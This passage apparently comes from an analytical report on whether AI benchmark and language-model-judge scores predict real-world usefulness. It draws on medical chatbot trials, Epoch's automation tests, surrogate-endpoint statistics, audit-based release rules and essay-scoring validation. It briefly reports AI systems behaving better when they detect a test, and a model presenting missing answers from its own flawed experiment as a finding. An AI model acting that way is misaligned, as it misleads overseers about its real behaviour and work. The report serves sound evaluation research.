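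The data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people would achieve with a chatbot today. The participants weren't ill, and the cases involved common conditions that many people could look up. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether the people using them would also do better. A model that asked better questions could prevent much of the first loss. The second may be harder to prevent, because it depends partly on how people weigh advice. Doctors have had similar trouble. In an earlier study that the team cites, physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

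### Two-thirds of the criteria, none of the tasks

More recently, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It applied the standards it expects of employees. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

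The two results are compatible because a rubric score averages over criteria, while a piece of work is usable only if it meets all the essential ones. Suppose a task has ten essential criteria and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it would succeed 60% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, so these figures exaggerate the drop, but they show how the average score can be respectable when almost none of the work is usable, and how the usable share can rise quickly once the average gets close to 100%.

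Some failures also matter more than the points lost for them under a rubric. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. This mistake spoils the experiment but might lose only a few points.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so leading the index was no evidence that a model could take over these tasks. This evidence all comes from one employer and a handful of tasks.

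### Scores that did track usefulness

For basic chart-making, a good result in Epoch's test went along with real use. Hong and colleagues dropped this task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Because they dropped it, the 65% average and the finding that models failed every task describe only work that models couldn't yet do.

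The patch study offers better evidence on this side. Across its five models, the test score rose by roughly 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by some 18, a gap of about 9.6 points a year. Broadly, maintainers accepted more patches from the models that passed more tests. The developer trials give weaker evidence of the same pattern. In them, the apparent effect of AI went from a slowdown to a speedup while benchmark scores were rising. As with ImageNet, scores seem to have shown the direction of progress fairly well but its level poorly.

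None of these comparisons matches a language-model judge's verdict on each output with what later happened to that output, so the contract company can't learn from them how often lawyers will rely on a summary that its judge has passed.

### A collection of failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. They list 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law, although their table's caption gives the number as 24. Two of the legal cases resemble the contract example. In one, lawyers relied on six plausibly formatted court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. In the other, a commercial legal research tool gave false information on 33% of queries.

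The cases show that such failures happen in many fields, but they can't show how often. Mondal and Bhardwaj give no rule for choosing them, and each was included because something went wrong. Someone searching for failures could collect 28 cases whether benchmarks misled buyers 5% of the time or 95%. Estimating the rate would require a list of deployments drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes.

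Many of the cases also have little to do with language models. They include a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care, and a hospital system for detecting sepsis. The evidence is uneven. In one entry, the claim that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken students' learning is an inference from research on memory. In the sepsis entry, the only result given is that outside testing found high or reasonable performance, but the main text reports that the system missed 67% of cases.

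One of Mondal and Bhardwaj's categories adds to the studies above because it separates how well people do while using a system from what they can do later without it. A student who uses AI may hand in better work but learn less. Junior lawyers who rely on summaries may likewise become slower to notice an unusual clause, and a record of reworked summaries wouldn't show this.

### Why grades and outcomes differ

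The studies point to several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | In the contract example | Would a better grader remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria | The rubric covers the law but not clause numbers | Yes, once somebody adds the criteria |
| Missing interaction | The test allows one draft, but a lawyer could ask for corrections | Only if the test includes the exchange |
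| The user's part | A lawyer uploads the contract without its schedules, or ignores a correct warning | No, because the result depends on the lawyer |
| Recognition of a test | The assistant behaves better when it detects a test | No, because the graded behaviour isn't typical |

Missing criteria explain much of the gap in the patch studies. They are also the easiest cause for a judge to address, because documentation and style are much easier to add to a rubric than to an executable test. New models still show the problem. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that Fable 5.2's code passed the functional checks on 64.8% of tasks but the security checks on only 36.9%. Endor Labs sells security software. A buyer who saw only the functional score would miss the security failures. But someone has to know which criteria are missing, and the surest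 way to find out is to ask the people who reject the work.

Interaction can make results better or worse, so a developer can't assume that a score from a single attempt is a lower or upper bound on performance in use. The models in the patch study would probably have done better with a reviewer's comments, so their one-attempt acceptance rate may understate their value to a patient maintainer. In the Oxford trial, conversation made the results worse because the models no longer had all the information that the written cases had supplied.

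The user's contribution to the result is the hardest to measure from outputs alone. The same summary may help a senior lawyer who spots and fixes its weak paragraph, but mislead a junior one who copies it into a letter. In the Oxford trial, simulated users were too unlike real people to stand in for them.

According to METR's *Progress Report*, AI systems are also typically aware when someone is testing them, and they behave better then. Even a perfect grader would therefore measure behaviour that customers don't always get.

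## When a change in the judge's score predicts a change in the outcome

Suppose the company starts recording, for every summary, the judge's verdict and whether a lawyer relied on the summary without reworking it. Lawyers rely on 69% of the summaries that the judge passes and only 25% of those it fails, so the verdict helps predict whether a lawyer will rely on a summary. If the developers then change the assistant and the judge's pass rate goes up, lawyers may still rely on a smaller share of the new version's summaries than of the old version's.

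### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A trial that waits to see which patients die can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate that responds sooner. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a well-known case in which the surrogate failed. Patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart problems. A drug reduced the arrhythmias and won approval, but later trials showed that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

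Arrhythmias predicted death when researchers compared patients with one another, but they didn't predict what the drug would do, because a drug can also affect survival in ways unrelated to arrhythmias.

To exclude such cases, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* lists two further requirements: the surrogate must predict the outcome, and any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the outcome.

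*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Even data that meet it don't prove that improving the surrogate improves the outcome, according to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*. One reason is that something else, such as a patient's general health, may affect both.

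The arrhythmia drug is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes outcomes worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes. The same thing could happen to the contract company if a new version of the assistant wrote smoother summaries but left out the clause numbers. The judge would pass more summaries, but lawyers would have to go back to the contract more often.

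| Per 1,000 summaries | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 690 | 800 |
| Passed summaries that lawyers rely on | 479 (69%) | 480 (60%) |
| Failed summaries that lawyers rely on | 76 (25%) | 40 (20%) |
| All summaries that lawyers rely on | 555 (55.5%) | 520 (52%) |

With either version, lawyers rely much more often on the summaries that the judge passes. But the new version raises the judge's pass rate by 11 points and lowers the share of summaries that lawyers rely on by 3.5 points. Prentice's condition fails because the version affects how often lawyers rely on summaries even when the judge's verdict is the same. Among summaries that the judge passes, lawyers rely on 69% of the old version's and 60% of the new version's.

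### Four claims about validity

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks when a team can release a change based on automated scores, without first trying it on users. Schultzberg separates four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Judge and experts give an output the same verdict | Both sets of grades for the same outputs |
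| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models as people do | Scores and human preferences for several models |
| Unit-level | Within one trial, the version affects the outcome only through the score | A score and an outcome for each user |
| Trial-level | Across many changes, the change in score predicts the change in outcome | Pairs of score changes and outcome changes from past releases |

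Most studies of judges compare scores with outcomes for individual outputs or across systems. METR, for example, compared test scores with maintainers' decisions on patches from five models. But a decision to release a product update depends on whether a change in the judge's score predicts a change in the outcome. Clinical researchers call this property trial-level surrogacy because they treat each trial of a treatment as one data point. For an AI product, each update, such as a new prompt or a different underlying model, counts as one trial.

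Prentice's condition is the unit-level claim. Schultzberg proves that neither the unit-level claim nor the trial-level claim implies the other, using a counterexample for each direction.

Suppose every change raises the score by one or two points, and within each trial the version affects the outcome only through the score. In half of the trials, higher scores lead to better outcomes, and the change improves the outcome by one point. In the other half, higher scores lead to worse outcomes, and the change lowers the outcome by one point. If the size of the score gain is unrelated to which half a trial belongs to, the risk of harm is 50% for either gain. Prentice's condition holds in every trial, but the score gain does not help in deciding which changes to release.

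Now suppose that every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, but the score of any single output is noisy. Two outputs with the same score can then have different expected outcomes if they come from different versions, so Prentice's condition fails. But the noise averages out over thousands of outputs, so the average score change predicts the outcome change perfectly.

### Learning from past changes

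To find out whether its judge has trial-level surrogacy, the company needs a log of past changes. For each change, the company records how much the judge's score moved on the test contracts and how much the outcome moved in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version. The two measurements can come from different summaries, because each pair describes a change as a whole.

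If the company has only one past change, in which the score rose by two points and reliance by half a point, it can't tell whether that ratio is typical. With many past changes, it can see how widely the outcomes scatter around the trend, and so estimate how often a change with a given score gain is harmful. This estimate assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg considers the strongest assumption in the analysis.

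Measurement noise makes the relationship in such a log look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's example is a customer-support agent whose outcome is the share of problems it resolves without a handoff to a human or a repeat contact within seven days. The variances below are in squared percentage points.

| | Variance of the true changes | Variance of the measurement noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
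| Score | 4 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 |
| Outcome | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 |

Reliability is the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences between changes. Suppose the true score changes explain 60% of the variation in the true outcome changes, so that R² is 0.6. In a large log, the observed R² would be:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that got 0.24 from its log might abandon a useful judge. A/B tests and evaluations normally report standard errors, so the team can subtract the noise from the observed variances and estimate the true R². Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes in which both measures contained as much noise as signal. When the true R² was 0.5, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. The corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17, so even 200 past changes give only a rough idea of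 the relationship.

### Ship, test or kill

With these numbers, Schultzberg derives a rule that sends each new change to one of three fates: ship it, kill it, or run an A/B test. It assumes that the true changes in score and outcome follow a joint bell curve. In the example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. If x is the measured score change, the predicted outcome change is:

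0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The slope is small because outcomes vary much less than scores. Actual outcome changes scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. The risk of a zero or negative effect is at most 10% if the prediction is at least 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.277 points, above zero. That requires a measured score gain of at least 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, a change that lowers the score by 3.02 points or more has at most a 10% chance of improving the outcome, so the team can drop it.

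Any change that moves the score by between −3.02 and 2.94 points goes to an A/B test. A two-point gain, for example, still leaves about a 19% risk that the change doesn't help users or harms them. Under this rule, about a fifth of all changes need no live test, though that share depends heavily on how strongly changes in the score predict changes in the outcome.

| True R² | Ship above | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
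|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

A more precise evaluation also helps. Halving the noise in the score lowers the threshold for shipping from 2.94 to 2.36 points when R² is 0.6. The risk is 10% only for changes right at the threshold, and it averages about 5% over all shipped changes.

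These figures assume that the team knows the true relationship between changes in the judge's score and changes in the outcome. A real team has to estimate it from a log of past changes, and chance patterns in that log can make the threshold too low. In simulations with a target risk of 5%, about 3% of shipped changes were harmful on average, but the share exceeded the target for 20% of logs with 100 past changes, 13% of logs with 200 and 6% of logs with 400. Few teams have run 400 comparable A/B tests on one product.

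### A judge that treats the new version differently

The rule uses the score change, so any judge bias that differs between the old and new versions affects it. Error rates that are equal for both versions only shrink the score changes, and if those rates also stay the same from one change to the next, R² doesn't change. Schultzberg works out what happens when the judge's sensitivity is three points lower for the new version, for example because it grades the new style more harshly.

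| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good outputs | 63% | 65% | +2.0 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.87 | |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| Judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

With equal error rates on both versions, the judge's score would have risen by 1.7 points, or 85% of the true gain. But the judge fails an extra 3% of the new version's good outputs. Good outputs make up 65% of the new version's total, so these extra failures lower its score by 1.95 points. The score therefore falls by 0.25 points even though the new version is better.

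If the team knows only that each error rate differs by no more than three points between versions, the true change could lie between −3.8 and +3.2 points. Expert grades of outputs from both versions would narrow that range. A log of past changes also offers some protection, because biases that vary from one change to the next add scatter to the relationship between score and outcome, which raises the threshold for shipping. This protection depends on the next change affecting the judge in much the same way as past ones did.

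### Which past changes are comparable

Schultzberg shows that pooling all past changes in one log, as a team short of data will want to do, can create a relationship that doesn't exist within any one kind of change. Suppose prompt edits tend to lower both the score and the outcome by about three units, while model swaps tend to raise both by about three. Within each kind, the score change doesn't predict the outcome change. The combined log nevertheless has an R² of 0.81, because the score change identifies which kind of change was made, which the team already knew. The score change still doesn't help the team distinguish a good model swap from a bad one.

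In a simulation, the R² between changes in the judge's score and changes in the outcome was 0.72 for prompt edits, 0.02 for model swaps, and 0.27 for the combined log. Under a rule based on the combined log and aimed at a 5% risk, 9.8% of the model swaps shipped, and 10.6% of those were harmful. A rule based on model swaps alone would have required a score gain of 13.5 points and sent every swap to a live test. Schultzberg therefore wants teams to define the kinds of change before they estimate anything.

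Sorting changes by kind works only if the team can tell the kinds apart. When one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome, the estimated R² was nearly right, but 26% of the shipped changes were harmful, compared with a target of 10%. The largest score gains can come disproportionately from that hidden group, where they are less predictive of better outcomes.

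Many teams run A/B tests only on changes that have passed a check on their scores, so the log covers a narrow range of score changes. Subtracting the measurement noise can then remove more variation than the log contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated R² is 1 although the true value is 0.6. A statistical correction exists, but the team has to know what the check was to use it.

### Headlines and clicks

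Schultzberg tried the method on a public archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. The analysis used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get.

Both measurements were precise, with a reliability of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. But the corrected R² was only 0.023, so the changes in clarity explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. At a 10% risk, the rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 changes to a live test.

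This is weak evidence about whether judges can predict clicks, because the judge was rating something else. A headline that gives away the point of an article may be clearer and still attract fewer clicks. Pooling the results could also have obscured a relationship within one kind of headline change. Schultzberg sorted the changes into ten kinds, with 9 to 27 in each, and found no clear relationship in any of them, but the groups were too small to rule one out. The analysis does show that high precision doesn't help if a score measures the wrong thing, and that the rule defaults to testing when the log contains no evidence that the score can be trusted.

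*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used the same archive and the same model, but had the model stand in for readers by predicting the click rate instead of judging quality. In 417 experiments that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't, the question phrasing lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points on average. The model's predictions gave a drop of 0.045 points, which is in the right direction but only 39% of the size.

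Persson and colleagues then used real click data to learn how predictions relate to actual rates. Their two most flexible methods gave drops of 0.072 and 0.079 points. They describe this as closing the gap because the remaining difference from the human result is within sampling error, but the estimated drops are still about a third smaller than that result. The result is also an average for one kind of headline change, and a team deciding on a particular headline needs to know how far individual effects differ from that average.

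### Changes unlike any before

Persson and colleagues also propose a way to test surrogacy with past data. A model learns to predict human outcomes from the surrogate, and researchers check whether its errors average zero on other data from past experiments. If the average clearly differs from zero, the test refutes surrogacy, assuming the model has learned the relationship correctly. An average near zero doesn't confirm surrogacy, because the relationship can hold for every past treatment and fail for the next one.

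For a truly novel change, nobody can verify the surrogate without human outcomes. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to defend where skipping the experiment would save the most. They recommend a small pilot with real users, and a larger one when the change is more novel or a mistake would do more harm.

Their argument is about simulated participants, but it applies equally to Schultzberg's rule, which depends on the next change resembling those in the log. If the contract company has a record of 200 prompt edits, it may reasonably use that record to judge the next prompt edit. The record is of little use for judging a switch from the written summary to a chat in which lawyers ask questions about the contract. Deciding when a change is too different for the record to apply takes judgment, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to treat larger changes as prompt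 edits.

### A rule that hides its own failures

Once the team adopts the rule, it stops collecting the evidence needed to check it. Every change logged before then has a measured outcome. Afterwards, the team runs A/B tests only on changes that move the judge's score by a middling amount, between −3.02 and 2.94 points in the example, so it never learns how the changes it shipped without a test turned out. If the contract company's thresholds were anything like these, the version without clause numbers would ship untested because of its 11-point gain, and the remaining tests would not show that lawyers were relying on fewer summaries.

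Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the remaining tests can solve the problem, because whatever those tests show, the rate of harm among the shipped changes could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The remedy is a randomised audit, in which the team picks a random share of the changes it was about to ship and runs an A/B test on those as well. Random selection matters because a team that audits only the changes it doubts will learn nothing about the ones it trusts. The audits needn't delay a release, because the team can ship the change and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. In the support-agent example, audited changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a lower average is a warning.

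A simulation shows how much the audits matter. In each round, the team considered 150 changes. From the seventh round on, true gains of more than two points in the judge's score began to predict worse outcomes, as might happen if developers had learned to raise the score without improving outcomes. Without audits, the team kept shipping about 19 changes a round. About 31% of these, or roughly six per round, were harmful, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%.

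| | Monitoring ordinary A/B tests | Auditing 40% of shipped changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations that detected the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Harmful changes shipped after the break, per simulation | 59 | 23 |

With audits, the team typically noticed after three or four rounds and went back to testing everything. An audit rate of 40% is high, and a lower rate would also work, but more slowly. Auditing is hardest for teams that ship few changes on scores alone, since they need a high rate to collect any audits. But they save few experiments anyway, so they lose little by testing every change.

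### Checking each new version

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, take a different approach. Instead of relying on a history of past changes, they check each new version against a small sample of the measure that the team cares about. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect target grades for a small share of the current version's outputs, and fit a curve that converts the judge's score into an expected grade. The curve can also take account of features such as length.
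2. Apply the curve to the judge's scores for the new version's outputs, and average the results.
3. Collect target grades for some 50 to 200 of the new version's outputs, and test whether the curve's errors average zero. If they don't, fit a new curve or decline to report a score.

Landesberg and Narayan use the term "mean transport" for the assumption that the errors average zero on the new version. This assumption is weaker than Prentice's condition because it allows the curve's predictions to be too high for long contracts and too low for short ones, as long as the two errors cancel. A team that cares about long contracts has to test them separately.

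A test of the method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with answers from five versions of a chatbot. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the target grades came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. With target grades for 5% of the prompts, the method put 99% of pairs of versions in the right order, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 grade everything. Across all sample sizes and shares of target grades, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

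Much of that success came from the judge and the easy comparisons. The uncorrected scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, and four of the ten pairs involved a version designed to be unhelpful. The correction improved the error bars more than the ordering. Nominal 95% intervals around the uncorrected scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

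The unhelpful version failed the check, as it should have. The curve overrated its answers by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale, though it still ranked them last. In a separate test on programming tasks, where running the code showed whether a solution was correct, GPT-4o mini overrated its own solutions by 6.5 points, and the check detected that too.

But GPT-5 is a language model, so the main experiment shows that a cheap judge can predict the scores of an expensive one. It does not test whether the cheap judge can predict expert grades or outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan expect real users of the method to take their target grades from people or business results.

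For the contract company, the target would be whether lawyers rely on a summary. Step 3 would then require sending the new version's summaries to some lawyers, in effect a small live trial. For the version without clause numbers, a curve fitted to the old version would predict that lawyers rely on 0.80 × 69% + 0.20 × 25%, or about 60%, of the summaries, but they actually rely on 52%. With 200 lawyers' decisions, the check would detect this error about 70% of the time, but with 50 it would do so only about a quarter of the time. Passing the check on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the curve still works.

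Schultzberg's rule can let some changes skip a live test, but it needs a long record of comparable A/B tests. Landesberg and Narayan's method works without that record but requires new target grades for every version.

### A support agent at a bank

Few companies have published both judge scores and business results for a series of changes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports both for Nubank, a bank whose support agent answers customers asking where their new card is. The team wrote yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent had handled the delivery data correctly, and three specialists labeled examples. After automatic prompt tuning, a language-model judge matched the specialists' majority verdict on 73% to 89% of held-out items on the four checks with reported accuracy.

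Nubank then compared ten versions of the agent with its old support system in live A/B tests. The main outcome was a satisfaction score based on how likely customers said, right after the conversation, they were to recommend the service. The two versions with the largest falls in the failure rate measured by the judge, about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, up to 37 points. A version whose failure rate barely changed had almost no gain in satisfaction. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by as much as 29 points, so the agent probably did not improve its ratings just by passing difficult customers to human staff.

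Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong and conclude that their judges reliably predict results in production. This is the most direct evidence so far that judge scores can track outcomes across versions of one product, and the judges were far from perfect on individual conversations. But their discussion of the result includes no correlation coefficient or confidence interval, and the ten versions are weaker evidence than they seem.

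The old system could only search a knowledge base or hand the customer to a person. Later versions could look up a delivery and order a replacement card, which would please customers and raise the judge's scores. Each version built on earlier ones and was compared with the same starting point, so the ten results aren't ten independent changes. The team also used the judge's scores to drop unpromising versions, and this kind of selection can make Schultzberg's correction inaccurate. The results are good evidence that the judge can recognise a much better agent, but weaker evidence that a two-point improvement in the next version would please customers.

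The comparison closest to an ordinary update is a switch of the underlying model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which also required changing the prompt. Failure rates fell on every check except conciseness, and the live results improved. This is one pair of changes in the same direction, whereas Schultzberg's example uses 200 pairs.

Nubank applied the same process to four other agents, and satisfaction rose for all of them. But the relation between the judge's scores and satisfaction differed greatly across agents.

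| Agent | Fall in the judge's failure rate | Rise in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20 to 25 points | 37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limits | 15 and 11 points on two of three checks | 4.5 points |

A team that extrapolated from the card-delivery agent would have expected a gain of about six points for debt management and probably well over ten for credit limits. The checks differ between agents, so a one-point fall in the failure rate doesn't mean the same thing for each, and Nubank would need a separate record of past changes for every agent.

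## A validation design that covers every step

None of the methods so far covers every step from a judge's verdict to a decision, so the contract company has to combine several of them. Testing organisations faced a similar problem long before language models could grade. Ellis Page developed the first essay-marking program in the 1960s, and in 2008 a program called e-rater began helping to mark essays in the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants.

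### Criteria from essay marking

E-rater measures features of an essay such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organisation, and combines them using weights chosen to match human marks. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, had to decide how closely the marks needed to match. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) ask for five kinds of evidence. The program should suit the purpose of the test, agree with human markers, and give marks that relate to independent measures of the same skill. These results should hold across different tasks, and developers should examine the consequences for test-takers, including subgroups.

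Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, set out the guidelines that ETS applied to e-rater:

| Evidence | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Agreement with human marks | Correlation and weighted kappa of at least 0.70 |
| Loss relative to agreement between two humans | No more than 0.10 on either statistic |
| Gap between average human and machine marks | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |
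| The same gap within each subgroup | No more than 0.10 standard deviations |
| Relation to independent measures, such as course grades | Similar for human and machine marks; no fixed limit |

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first three limits are widely used. The figure of 0.70 was chosen because a correlation of that size accounts for about half the variance in scores.

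The contract judge's correlation and kappa are both 0.69 for System A, so it would narrowly miss the first limit. Its one-point bias on System A is about 0.02 standard deviations. Its bias on System B, the rival with the polished summaries, is 6.9 points, or just under 0.15 standard deviations of the expert grades. That is within the limit for the overall average but exceeds the stricter limit for subgroups. If the company treated each system as a subgroup, it would catch the bias that made the worse system look better.

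On the GRE, too, the problems showed up in subgroups. E-rater's marks were close to human marks for most groups, but much higher for essays from mainland China. Wendler and Bridgeman report no such gap in Taiwan, where people speak the same language. Later work suggested e-rater was too lenient on grammar and gave too much credit for length. These results supported ETS's decision to use e-rater only as a check on a human marker. If the two disagreed, another human read the essay.

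ETS also compared essay marks with other evidence of writing ability from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. One human marker's scores correlated at 0.31 with trained raters' grades for the students' coursework, and e-rater's scores correlated at 0.24. For grades in writing-heavy courses, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.27. E-rater was only a little worse than a human marker, but neither was a strong guide to writing outside the exam, and a program that reproduced the human marks perfectly would have been no better a guide than the human marker.

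### Nonsense essays with high marks

Agreement figures usually come from essays by people trying to write well. ETS therefore invited 27 people, including linguists and writing specialists, to try to fool an early version of e-rater. On their 63 essays, two human readers' marks correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's marks correlated with theirs at only about 0.4. E-rater was within one point of the human readers 65% of the time, compared with 93% on ordinary essays. One of the most effective tricks was to repeat paragraphs several times.

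ETS added filters, but in 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three students found a more extreme way to fool the program. They spent four weeks writing software that turned one to three keywords into an essay of gibberish, full of long and rare words (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. One of the top-scoring essays included the statement that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

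In ordinary essays, writers who use a large vocabulary and write at length usually make sense as well. A program that measures only vocabulary and length can therefore agree with readers who follow the argument. High agreement on such essays shows that the two sets of marks are correlated among those writers, but it doesn't show why, and the correlation may no longer hold once people learn which features earn marks.

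ETS researchers responded with a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), that separated the generated essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, and human markers had given each of those the lowest mark or judged it unscorable. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that the detector covers just one way of gaming the program. Perelman objects that no student could run the generator in an exam, and argues that the real danger is students who memorise rare words and pad their essays.

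The evidence for that danger is weaker. In an earlier ETS study, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones left 80% to 90% of e-rater's marks unchanged, though a well-coached student might replace more. A human also read every real GRE essay, so gibberish was unlikely to earn a 6. The gibberish experiment is therefore strong evidence against using e-rater alone, but much weaker evidence against using it as a check.

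The contract company's judge would presumably reject gibberish. But its 87% agreement rate comes from summaries that nobody had optimised to score well with it, so the figure may not hold if the company trains its assistant on the judge's grades.

Recent validation work still relies heavily on agreement with human markers. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) examined a program for marking New Zealand's national literacy assessment. The program's weighted kappa with human markers averaged 0.717. Dong and colleagues put the usual figure between two humans at about 0.6, but that figure comes from other assessments, so it doesn't show how well two humans would agree on these essays. They found no evidence of bias by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic background.

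Their detailed results are less reassuring than the averages. The program's marks averaged 0.12 standard deviations below the human marks, which is within ETS's limit, but the gap exceeded 0.15 in four of the 16 combinations of task and marking criterion. For content on one task, it was 0.45. The program's marks for content, language and structure also correlated with one another above 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the human marks. Human inconsistency explains part of that difference, but the program may also distinguish less between the three qualities. The review had no independent measure of writing ability, and humans had marked only essays near the pass boundary. Dong and colleagues recommend using the program with continued human oversight.

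### Three nested samples

The contract company could collect independent evidence by tracking how customers use some of its summaries. Suppose it draws 10,000 summaries at random from its real workload and has the judge grade all of them. Experts grade a random 400 of these, and the company tracks a random 80 of the 400 to see whether customers' lawyers rely on them without reworking them. Each of those 80 summaries then has a judge's verdict, an expert grade and an outcome.

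Kim criticises developers' more common practice of using expert grades to show that a judge agrees with people, then discarding those grades and reporting only the judge's scores. The nested design keeps the expert grades in the estimate and adds outcomes.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose lawyers rely on 80% of the summaries that experts pass and 20% of those that experts fail. These rates are slightly higher than in the earlier example. Overall, lawyers rely on 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 62%, of the summaries. If the company used only the 80 outcomes, its margin of error would be:

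1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 80) = ±10.6 points

The company can do better by estimating the experts' pass rate from the larger samples and using the 80 outcomes only to find out how often lawyers rely on passed and failed summaries. The approximate variance of the combined estimate is:

variance = 0.16/80 + (0.80 − 0.20)² × V

The 0.16 is the variance in outcomes among summaries with the same expert grade, which is 0.80 × 0.20 for the passed summaries and 0.20 × 0.80 for the failed ones. V is the variance of the estimated expert pass rate. Prediction-powered inference makes the 400 expert grades as informative as about 740, so V is 0.70 × 0.30 / 740, or 0.00028. An error of one percentage point in the expert pass rate shifts the final estimate by 0.6 points, so we multiply V by 0.60², which gives about 0.0001.

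The total variance is therefore 0.0020 + 0.0001, or 0.0021, and the margin is 1.96 × √0.0021, or ±9.0 points. About 95% of the variance comes from having only 80 outcomes, so adding more judge grades would barely narrow the margin.

| Judge grades | Expert grades | Outcomes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 | ±10.6 points |
| None | 400 | 80 | ±9.2 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 80 | ±9.0 points |
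| 1,000,000 | 400 | 80 | ±9.0 points |
| 10,000 | 800 | 80 | ±8.9 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 180 | ±6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 320 | ±4.8 points |

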